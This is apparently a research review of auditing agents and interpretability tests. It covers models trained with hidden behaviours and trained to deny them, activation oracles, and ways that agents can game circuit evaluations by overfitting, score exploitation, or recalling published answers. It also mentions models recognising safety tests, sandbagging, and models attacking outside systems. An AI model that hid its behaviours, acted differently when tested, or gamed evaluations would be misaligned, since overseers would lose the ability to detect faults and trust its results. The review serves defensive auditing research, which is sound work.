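Testing a single target model can't show which auditing tools work generally. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They instilled the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on replies that revealed nothing or KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which also penalised confessions.

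The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten predictions at the end of each audit. An audit succeeded if any prediction matched the hidden behaviour. An agent might sometimes succeed just by listing common faults, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates themselves.

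| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box, meaning they didn't look inside the model. With text completion, the target continues plain text with no chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the opening words of its reply. In the scaffolded versions, another model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results to the agent. Honesty steering is a white-box tool, meaning one that reads or changes activations. It adds a direction meant to make the target more honest.

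User sampling was particularly good at exposing a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Agents rarely noticed this in normal chats, and no white-box tool helped. When the agents used scaffolded user sampling, the target generated users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agents then compared how the target treated users from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 audits of another.

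The targets' training had a large effect on the agents' success. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning, but only 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations and then with KTO. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the document-trained models, probably because they had learned the behaviour from documents and would readily continue a similar document. On the conversation-trained models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

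White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and then with supervised fine-tuning, average success stayed at about 34%. On the KTO models, agents did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. This is disappointing because the training against confession used adversarial prompts and prefilled replies, so one might have expected it to weaken black-box tools more than white-box tools.

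These results count against the tools Sheshadri and colleagues tested more than against auditing with knowledge of mechanisms in general. None of the tools gave the agent a circuit with specified connections. The behaviours were also narrow, and researchers had deliberately trained them in. Hidden behaviour that developed some other way might be harder to bring out by prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

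### Useful evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested the tools without an agent, by judging whether their output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three likely reasons for it.

The simplest explanation is that agents didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the audits that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never used it. The scaffolded version reliably revealed some behaviours in models trained on documents, but agents with the ordinary tool succeeded in only about 15% of audits for those same behaviours. When agents used prefilling, they often chose opening words that the target model would probably have written anyway.

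Tools could also distract the agents. Honesty steering often made targets report faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and missed some behaviours they would normally have found.

Relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model hard-coded the expected results of programming tests instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded by asking generic coding questions. A correct circuit could likewise fail to help an auditor who can't tell which unusual behaviour it implies.

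In one case, sparse autoencoder features led agents to a model's hidden behaviour, which was opposition to AI regulation. Agents succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, using its features for regulation and governance to decide what to ask about. But they succeeded in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling, and the same number with text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model while developing the tools, so a model they had not used would have been a fairer test.

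The gap may shrink as agents improve, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, well behind the current best, and a stronger agent might use the same evidence better. Comparing tools with one fixed agent shows how much each tool helps that agent, and the results could change with a different agent.

### Asking a model about another model's activations

Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools in these audits. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Agents using one found the opposition to regulation in 14 of 16 audits and did better than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, where no tool added more than 2.1 points, oracles gave no clear gain.

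*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that the oracles it tested often gave answers too vague to check, and gave confident but invented details when asked to be specific. Many apparent successes could also come from what the paper calls text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, as any language model could, without detecting anything the target model was computing but hadn't written.

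*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) answered some of these criticisms. Part of the poor performance came from how people had scored the oracles. On one sycophancy test, an oracle had an accuracy of 50% because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But it usually gave "yes" a higher score when "yes" was right than when it was wrong, and its AUC-ROC was 0.83.

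The researchers also trained better oracles, using more suitable questions and activations from several layers. On their own tests, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and the answers became less vague. The researchers still call the capability gains marginal and say the oracles often make things up.

Asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers reduces this problem. On a task of finding a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least 80% of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but this covered only 19.4% of the questions. An auditor could use such answers as leads and ignore the rest. However, these tests measure the accuracy of the oracle's answers, so they don't show whether an auditing agent would find more hidden behaviour with it.

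### Should interpretability be judged by its usefulness?

Lindsey and colleagues argue that a method, like a microscope, is best judged by the discoveries it leads to. Neel Nanda, whose interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, wants a more practical test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective task that researchers can study now as a stand-in for a future safety problem.

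His team's work on sparse autoencoders led him to this view. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, and he thinks it learned little from this. When the team then used them for practical tasks, it found them good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than simple probes and steering vectors at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

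Nanda thinks practical tasks help with two problems. Researchers can easily fool themselves, so they need an objective check on whether their findings are true. A true finding may also be useless, so the task should resemble something that matters. He leaves room for curiosity, but his team aims to look for an objective check after about two weeks of exploration. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), his team's statement, presents the team's change in approach as a move towards solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

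Samuel Marks, who led the work on using SHIFT to remove a gender cue from a classifier, also wants researchers to demonstrate practical uses. He expects ordinary training methods to work better when people can easily observe the problem in a model's behaviour. He therefore thinks interpretability research should focus on problems that are harder to observe, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. By this standard, an audit is a good test of interpretability only if simple prompting doesn't expose the behaviour.

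The main objection is that a technique can be useful in an audit without giving a true account of how the model works, as one of Nanda's own examples shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers suppressed this recognition by subtracting the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user. This let them continue testing, but it didn't explain how the model recognised tests.

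An accurate account of a mechanism can also turn out to be useful only much later, or never. Lindsey and colleagues found a reward-model feature in a study that wasn't an audit, and other researchers later used its location to help decide where to train their NLA. A practical task given in 2025 might not have shown that the finding was useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "pragmatic" interpretability, which is aimed at practical safety tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability, which is aimed at complete understanding.

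Nanda is right that practical tasks can expose false findings, but only if a false finding would make the task go worse. Subtracting a direction, for example, can work even if nobody can explain the mechanism. If an audit succeeded with the true circuit and did worse with no circuit or a false one, that would be evidence that the circuit is correct as well as useful.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

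One reason to study internal mechanisms is that models may increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can do this much better than earlier Claude models, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading what it writes. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on outside systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was representing internally when it acted.

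Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such translations in its monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Lindsey's comparison is a judgement about which research will help soonest, and it isn't evidence for or against any particular circuit.

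## How could each test be passed without finding the right circuit?

A researcher who works out a circuit by hand usually tests a few candidates and has her own reasons for believing one of them. An AI agent can test thousands and keep whichever scores best. If the score alone decides whether anyone accepts the agent's work, the search will tend to favour circuits that benefit from flaws in the score, even if nobody intends to cheat. Gaming a test means passing it without having found the right mechanism, whether by intent or through optimisation.

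An agent can game a circuit test in three ways. It can optimise for a score that sometimes ranks a wrong circuit above the right one. It can reuse the same test prompts until some candidate does well on them by luck. Or it can recall the answer from published research. Each problem needs its own remedy because new prompts, for example, can expose a circuit that did well by luck but don't correct a score that ranks circuits wrongly.

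### Optimising against the score

Geng and colleagues replaced half of the greater-than circuit while keeping its size fixed. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness under zero ablation. A search that maximises this score would tend to select such circuits.

Using several scores at once only partly protects against choosing the worse circuit. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%) of discovered circuits for pretrained models.

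In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) turned faithfulness into a training signal. A policy, here a small neural network that chooses what to cut, starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranks highest. It removes edges in steps until it decides to stop. Its reward at each step is the change in

Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 × max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of edges left, f is faithfulness measured by KL divergence, and the target τ is the faithfulness of the full set of 3,000 edges. The first term rises as the circuit shrinks, and the second penalizes faithfulness below the target. Once the circuit is below the target, losing another 0.01 of faithfulness lowers the reward by 0.05, and removing 150 edges raises it by the same amount. The policy can therefore increase its reward by cutting any part of the mechanism that has many edges but little effect on faithfulness.

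Khadka trained one policy on 12 behaviours (four versions each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion) and applied it to seven others. To check for reward hacking, Khadka used three tests:

- **Ground-truth recovery.** The circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers had identified. Over the six new behaviours with published components, the policy's circuits contained 42 of 44.
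- **Necessity.** Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour. Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04.
- **Specificity.** A random circuit of the same size should fail. Its faithfulness was about zero every time.

These results make it unlikely that the policy found circuits unrelated to the behaviours, but a circuit several times too large could pass all three tests. Missing components lower the recovery score but unnecessary ones don't, so the whole model would get a perfect recovery score. The circuits Khadka tested had 480 to 1,175 edges, while ACDC reached a faithfulness of at least 0.9 on six of the seven behaviours with only 67 to 217 edges.

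The wrong circuit can pass the necessity test because, as Li and Subramani found, ablating another task's circuit can do about as much damage. Khadka's policy produces circuits for 19 behaviours, so a natural next check would be to ablate each circuit and measure the damage to the other 18 behaviours. The specificity test is also easy to pass, because random circuits this small usually lack an important edge.

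Khadka made one harder comparison, with the edges that EAP-IG ranked highest. At equal size, the policy's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours, so the policy did more than copy the ranking. But this comparison uses the same score the policy learned to maximise. Each behaviour also had only 20 pairs of prompts, and Khadka kept the most faithful of several attempts.

Finding no gaming is informative only if the agent had something to gain from it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied this in an agent that designs machine-learning pipelines and gives reasons for its choices. A verifier reverses each stated choice and measures how much performance drops. They measured the agent's incentive to game the verifier by dividing the verifier's average contribution to the reward by the standard deviation of the pipelines' accuracy.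 In their original system this ratio was at most 0.089, so the agent had little to gain from gaming the verifier.

They then raised the ratio as high as 63.7. The agent still didn't discover the obvious trick of stating fewer, safer claims, although it shortened its lists by 18–35% on four of six tasks when told to. It may have missed the trick because its feedback didn't include the number of claims.

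Letting the agent use the verifier before submitting made more difference. On four of the six tasks, it then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. On one of these tasks, the verifier's score on unseen data fell from 0.034 to 0.016, though part of that drop may come from how the verifier scores small pipelines. The evidence is preliminary and doesn't involve circuits, but an agent that can run a necessity test before submitting could likewise drop every claim that fails, which would raise its pass rate without improving its explanation.

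### Overfitting to a reused test

Suppose 1,000 circuits each agree with the model on 90% of prompts in general, and their mistakes are independent. On 100 test prompts, the best of them will probably agree with the model on at least 98 by luck. An agent that keeps only that circuit would then report at least 98% agreement, though the circuit's rate on prompts in general is 90%.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks, using the same validation data for up to several hundred attempts. When the agents saw only their scores, performance on separate holdout data improved along with validation performance, and no overfitting appeared. When the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score no matter what, validation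 results were more than 10% better than holdout results at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Two of their controls could carry over to circuits. One limits the feedback to a single bit, telling the agent only whether a submission beat its previous best. Agents did as well with this as with full scores. The restriction also limits how far the measured accuracy can drift from the true accuracy:

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

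N is the number of possible sequences of answers the agent could have received, n is the number of test examples, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 examples, ε is 4.7 percentage points. With the 200 test prompts that Rai and colleagues set aside for each prompt family, the same formula gives 23.5 points, which is too loose to be very useful. Circuit researchers would need far larger test sets to benefit from this guarantee.

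The other control gives a short description of the winning strategy to a fresh agent that has never had access to the validation data. If the fresh agent can't match the result, the original probably depended on quirks of that data. The control flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. For circuits, researchers might give a fresh agent a written summary and new prompts, and ask it to find the mechanism again. This would not catch a flawed score, because the fresh agent could reproduce the wrong circuit.

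### Guarantees for tests chosen along the way

Researchers often check results as they come in, stop when the evidence looks good, and test more heavily where they have seen failures. Each of these habits can invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that remain valid with all three. The evaluator first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then estimates the average of a score between 0 and 1 over that population.

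To allow for repeated checking, Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A simple version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), with an interval of ±√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n) after n tests

The δₙ add up to δ, so the total error rate stays at or below δ no matter when the evaluator stops. After 2,000 tests at 95% confidence, the interval is ±0.070. It would be ±0.030 if the evaluator had fixed the number of tests at 2,000 in advance and looked only once. A more complex method that uses the observed variance reduced the interval to about ±0.005 for circuits on IOI.

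Weighting corrects for the extra tests of suspected failures. Suppose 1% of the declared interventions use a corrupted prompt containing the word "file", and the evaluator devotes half of the tests to these and draws the other half from the declared population. About 50.5% of the tests then involve "file", so each of those gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and every other test gets a weight of 2. The weighted average still estimates the score for the declared population. Because half of the tests are drawn from that population, no weight can exceed 2.

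The guarantee also needs a correction if someone picks the best of many circuits. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates, this widens the ±0.070 interval only to ±0.081. But the candidates have to be fixed before testing, so an agent that designs new circuits in response to the results would need fresh test samples for each new circuit.

Asiaee acknowledges that such guarantees cover the score, not the mechanism. In the IOI experiment, the score was the share of the normal logit difference that returned when researchers restored a circuit's activations during a run on a corrupted prompt. A circuit of just three name mover heads was certified for at least 90% recovery after 110 tests, and a 13-head circuit after 102.

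An agent could also pass by declaring an easy population of tests. In an image-classification experiment, one compressed network had a fidelity of 0.990 when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 0.689 when the chance was 50%. Someone other than the agent should therefore choose the population of tests.

### Recalling published answers

The most convenient way to judge an agent is to see whether it reproduces what human researchers found. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this with six published circuits, including IOI, greater-than and entity tracking. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received each circuit's components and had to explain what each one does. It could inspect attention, patch activations and write its own prompts, and it averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's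 explanations matched the published ones.

The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It had given little sign of this knowledge during the analysis, where it never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the published terms, and still made mistakes. The judge also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

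Researchers tested whether the agent was using its experiments by mixing each result with a shuffled version of itself. Accuracy fell clearly only when the shuffled version made up more than 70% of the mixture. That fall shows the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Its good performance at lower noise levels is ambiguous, because it may have remembered the answers or recognised the pattern through the noise.

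Shuffling the head numbers within each layer would be a more direct test, because an agent would then have to read its results to be right, instead of reciting the published roles by head number.

Another control traces where an answer came from. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that checks whether each correct value appeared in the output of code the agent ran, appeared in its input, or was typed in by the agent. This would catch an agent that names a head without running any code. It would be less useful after a routine patching experiment, because a table of results for all 144 heads contains every possible answer.

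Published explanations can also be wrong. Human researchers labelled one IOI head in Pythia-160M a "previous token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. If agents are scored against published explanations, an agent that recalled this label would score better than one that noticed the problem.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped every pair of heads in a circuit, measured the change, and checked whether the heads an agent had grouped together were more interchangeable than heads from different groups. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1:

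| Source of the groups | Average score on five circuits |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Published research | 0.02 to 0.21 |

The swap test detects some real structure, but it evaluates only the grouping. An agent could pass by calculating the swap distances, grouping the heads accordingly and attaching a false explanation to each group. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

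### Models with known circuits

An agent might pass a test by recalling a published circuit. Researchers can prevent this by using a model that has no published circuit, and they can still mark the agent's answers if they built the model around a circuit they chose. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, AgenticInterpBench, which uses 84 of the small transformers in InterpBench. It gives each of the 163 circuit components one of five labels, such as "aggregator" or "router", and a description of what the component does. Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two IOI models because an agent might remember that circuit.

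The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it labelled 79% of the components correctly. Always answering "mapper", the most common label, would score 44%. The written explanations were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

Most failures came during validation. The three strongest models usually based their proposals on what they had observed, but then planned an incomplete test or wrote code that didn't run. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran successfully, compared with 93% for Claude, whose plans were weaker.

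The agent could also skip validation with little loss of accuracy. Without this step, Claude's label accuracy fell from 79% to 73%, and Qwen's rose from 67% to 68%. Khan and colleagues then gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same information but no prescribed procedure. It intervened on the model in only 15 of them, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Claude Code still described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did. If a benchmark marks only the final answer, good guesses will therefore earn credit, even when the true circuit is known.

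Known-circuit models are also simpler than natural ones, and the circuits in this benchmark average about two components. On a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, HyVE explained eight components correctly with Claude but only one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models scored similarly on the benchmark. Gemini often labeled a component as causing the answer because the component's activity correlated with the answer.

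### How the tests compare

No published study seems to have compared how easily these tests can be gamed. *CircuitKIT* (2026) runs six kinds of check on the same circuit, including changes of wording and transfer to another task, but it compares circuits rather than the tests' resistance to optimisation. The table below combines evidence from separate studies. The column on what a shortcut has to achieve is reasoned entirely from how each test works. In the other columns, E marks entries based on experiments and R marks entries based on reasoning.

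| Test | What a shortcut has to achieve | Known weakness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | Outputs like the model's under the chosen ablation | The score can favour the worse circuit (E) | Check the score on known-circuit models and vary the ablation (R) |
| Error agreement | The same wrong answers as the model | A general push towards the wrong answer reproduces some errors (E) | Compare with a tuned output bias (E) |
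| Transfer | Good scores on every family tested | One circuit can merge two mechanisms (E) | Find a circuit on each family separately and test it on the others (E) |
| Failure prediction | A correct guess about which inputs fail | A feature can predict behaviour without causing it (E) | Intervene on the inputs that fail (E) |
| Targeted edit | The intended change, from any location | Trained edits can work at random heads (E) | Give matched random locations the same edit and training (E) |
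| Unlearning | Suppression of the old answers | Retraining can bring the knowledge back (E) | Relearning test on facts left out of retraining (E) |
| Audit | Discovery of the behaviour by any means | Prompting alone can find it (E) | Repeat the audit with no circuit and with a false one (R) |
| Match with published circuit | Recall of the paper | Claude could recite the IOI circuit (E) | Shuffle the head numbers (R) |
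| Match with known circuit | Correct labels for the components | An agent can guess many of them without intervening (E) | Require a successful intervention for each component (R) |

The controls vary in strength, and none guarantees that a circuit is right. Failure prediction and targeted edits look hardest to pass with a shortcut when researchers apply the controls in full, because the shortcut must then match the effects of particular interventions as well as the final answer. But this is a judgement based on studies with different models and tasks.

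To compare the tests directly, researchers could take models whose circuits are already known and run the same search algorithm with each test in turn as the reward, allowing the same number of attempts each time. They would then measure how much of the true circuit the search had found as its score rose. If the score kept rising after the search had stopped finding more of the circuit, the search would be exploiting a weakness in the test. Researchers would also need to count superfluous components, because otherwise a circuit could get full marks for recovery by including every component in the model.

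### Keeping tests away from the agent

Hidden prompt families make it harder for an agent to tune a circuit to the test. But hiding the prompts doesn't fix a flawed score. The Matryoshka circuits, for example, got their inflated CPR on MIB's secret test set. A correct circuit can also fail on a hidden family if the model handles those prompts by another mechanism, so researchers should intervene on the full model to check that it uses the same mechanism there. An agent also learns something about the hidden prompts from each result researchers release, so with unlimited submissions it can slowly learn them.

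Fixing predictions in advance makes it harder to choose the explanation after seeing the result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, committed every prediction and threshold to a version-controlled record before the relevant data existed or anyone had read it. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which examines failures when models are merged, 7 of 14 recorded predictions held, 4 failed and 3 had split results. The plan changed after an early result, but the record includes both the revision and the original verdict.

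Even a recorded prediction can be too safe to count as evidence. An agent could also run the experiment privately and then record the result as a prediction. To prevent this, someone else has to choose the test inputs after the agent has committed to its circuit and to a rule for making predictions from it.

An agent can't learn from earlier attempts at a test that is used only once. *Natural Ungrokking* reserves three trained models, which nobody has evaluated, for a later set of predictions. For circuits, researchers could generate a new set of prompts after each submission and use it once. But one test can't reliably separate two similar circuits, because on 200 prompts a circuit that agrees with the model 90% of the time will typically score anywhere from 86% to 94%. An agent's operator could also submit small variations as new circuits until one passes, unless the rules count every attempt.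 Once researchers publish a used test, it may end up in the training data of later agents, which could then recall its answers.

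## What does each test cost to run?

Generating fresh prompts for every circuit an agent submits takes few resources for some tests and a great many for others. Besides computing time, a test may need training runs, people to judge the results, or an existing account of the mechanism.

| Test | Runs of the model or circuit | Training runs | Prompts | Human work and prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
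| Faithfulness score | A few hundred | None | A few hundred pairs | Corrupted prompts that isolate the task |
| Error agreement | Tens of thousands if errors are rare | None | As many as it takes to find enough errors | A rule for the right answer |
| Transfer | Every circuit on every family | None, but discovery is repeated | Several hundred per family | Changes that leave the task the same |
| Failure prediction | Thousands to millions | One fit per location tried | Some that the model gets wrong | A causal model of the task |
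| Targeted edit | A few thousand if activations are copied | None, or one per location | Intended and unrelated tasks | Predicted side effects |
| Unlearning | Few compared with training | Hundreds with full controls | Forget, retain and reworded sets | A decision about what to remove |
| Audit | Whatever the agent requests | One target model per behaviour | Mostly written by the agent | A hidden behaviour and a judge |

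### Finding the circuit

The first step that takes compute is discovering the circuit, and transfer tests repeat it for every prompt family. Seth and colleagues timed discovery and two faithfulness checks on IOI in GPT-2 small, using 256 prompts for discovery and 256 for evaluation. EAP-IG took 87 seconds and ACDC took 3,322 seconds.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend finding several circuits under each condition and keeping the edges that most of them share. Finding three circuits for each of eight prompt families would require 24 runs. At the speeds above, those runs would take 35 minutes with EAP-IG or 22 hours with ACDC.

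EAP-IG is still fast on somewhat larger models. Seth and colleagues report 86 to 366 seconds per discovery run across six models, the largest being Phi-2, with 2.8 billion parameters. ACDC is harder to scale because it tests edges one at a time. On ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, Khadka found that it took between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes, or 11–62% of the number of edges. At the same percentages, Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly one million edges, would need 110,000 to 620,000 passes, each through a model about 65 times larger than GPT-2 small. This is only an extrapolation, but it explains why people use gradient estimates on models of that size.

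Khadka's trained policy needs about 2,500 passes per circuit, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC. Training the policy took about 600,000 passes, so it would have to find roughly 100 circuits before it used fewer passes overall than ACDC. This estimate assumes the policy needs no further training. Khadka's short extra training for each new behaviour improved the circuits but took about 40,000 passes, more than running ACDC from scratch.

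### Error agreement when errors are rare

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate error agreement to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of errors she needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

The figure of 385 errors assumes the least favourable case, in which the circuit matches half of them. GPT-2 small gets 0.884% of IOI prompts wrong, so finding 385 errors takes about 43,550 prompts (385 / 0.00884).

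Most of those prompts need only one run of the full model. The circuit has to run only on the errors and a sample of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues took this approach, searching 100,000 prompts for errors but scoring their circuits on only 10,884. If the researcher samples 385 correct answers, she needs about 43,550 model runs and 770 circuit runs. Templates generate the prompts, so nobody has to write each one.

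Testing docstring completion takes far fewer prompts, about 1,090, because the model gets 35.4% of them wrong. A fixed benchmark may not contain enough errors. Llama 3.1 8B makes 56 errors on MIB's 1,000 subtraction test prompts, which gives a margin of about 13 points. Zhang and colleagues left out MIB's addition and synthetic multiple-choice tasks because the models made only seven errors on the first and five on the second.

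Researchers can reuse the same errors for many circuits, but an agent can then overfit to them. Testing 1,000 candidates on one set of 770 prompts takes 770,000 circuit runs. Finding new errors for every candidate would take about 43.5 million prompts. A sensible compromise is to screen candidates on one set and save a second set for the few that pass.

Finding the cause of low error agreement takes far more compute than measuring it. When Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that would restore the missing errors, they ran two searches of up to 32 rounds each, testing up to 13 proposals per round on 42,584 prompts. That is up to about 35 million circuit runs, not counting the checks on whether they could remove heads again.

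### Failure prediction

Huang and colleagues report how many forward passes each prediction method needs per prompt. N is the number of tokens the model generates. Counterfactual simulation transplants a variable from the test prompt into each of K verified prompts.

The budget below assumes K is 20 and uses their test sets from three random samples, with 1,024 prompts in each and 3,072 in total. N is 98 for PriceTag, where the model writes a free-form reply, and 3 for IOI, where it only has to give a name.

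| Method | Passes per prompt | PriceTag total | IOI total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | N | 301,056 | 9,216 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.5N to N | 150,528–301,056 | 4,608–9,216 |
| Value probing | 0.5N | 150,528 | 4,608 |
| Counterfactual simulation | N × K | 6,021,120 | 184,320 |

These totals leave out the compute needed to locate the variable. Huang and colleagues trained each subspace on 10,000 pairs of prompts and also had to choose the layer, word position and number of directions. Trying every combination of ten layers and three positions would take 30 fits, or 300,000 pairs, before varying the number of directions. They lacked the compute to run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

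Counterfactual simulation needs no wrong answers for fitting, unlike an ordinary probe. A probe with 2,048 training examples, split evenly between right and wrong answers, needs 1,024 errors, and finding them takes about 51,200 prompts at 98% accuracy on IOI. Researchers still need errors to check either method's predictions.

The confidence score should be tried first because it requires no knowledge of the mechanism and takes a twentieth as much compute here. If it already predicts the errors well, counterfactual simulation can improve on it only a little. Predictions derived by reading a circuit also require human work. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists of brackets takes only a few runs to check, but a person first had to understand how the circuit measured nesting.

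### Edits and unlearning

Testing an edit that copies activations takes little compute. Trying it at one claimed location and 19 random ones, on 200 prompts each, requires 4,000 edited runs and no training. Compute rises quickly once each location needs its own training run. Seth and colleagues' fine-tuning comparison needed 48 runs, even with only one random seed, because it tested eight ways of choosing components in two models, with circuit-guided, random and full training for each.

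For unlearning, the number of training runs is

runs = M × (L + R + 1) × S × (1 + Q)

M is the number of models, L the number of localisation methods, R the number of random selections, S the number of seeds and Q the number of relearning runs after each attempt at unlearning. The 1 in the first bracket is for training the whole model.

An example study uses three models, three localisation methods, 19 random selections and three seeds. After each unlearning attempt, the researcher retrains the model on one half of the forgotten facts and tests it on the other half, then starts again from the unlearned model with the halves swapped, so Q is 2. The total is 3 × 23 × 3 × 3 = 621 runs, 207 for unlearning and 414 for relearning.

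The random selections account for most of the total. Using only one per model reduces the total to 135, but the lowest possible p-value within a model is then 1/2. Reaching 1/20 takes 19 random selections per model. Guo and colleagues, who also used three models, relied on computing resources from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

Researchers can avoid many of these runs by testing in stages. If a model still picks the fact it was edited to forget in a multiple-choice question, the edit has failed and doesn't need a relearning test. Researchers can also start with one model and test the others only if a localisation method beats the random selections.

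### Paying for audits and agents

Dollar figures are easier to find for agents than for circuit discovery. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), a study of agents that look for harmful fine-tuning, an average audit by one agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 took about 24 turns, several minutes and $1. The average fine-tuned model it audited cost $120.

At those prices, 16 audits with the true circuit, 16 with a false one and 16 with none would cost about $48, plus $120 for the target model. Repeating this for 14 hidden behaviours would cost about $2,350. These figures exclude the circuits and any tool for exploring them, and a stronger agent would probably cost more. Even so, the false-circuit control looks affordable enough to include.

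Agents that explain circuits do more work for each component. Haklay and colleagues recorded 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. At that rate, explaining their 64-head circuit for entity tracking takes about 910 calls. A simpler system, in which the same model explained a fixed set of results in one pass, scored about as well. The extra experiments therefore did little to raise the score, which also gave credit for remembered answers.

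The head-swapping test doesn't require paying experts for an answer key, but the number of runs grows with the square of the circuit's size. The test makes two swaps for each pair of heads on each of 40 prompts, which comes to 12,240 runs for 18 heads and 161,280 for 64.

### Costs that better agents may not reduce

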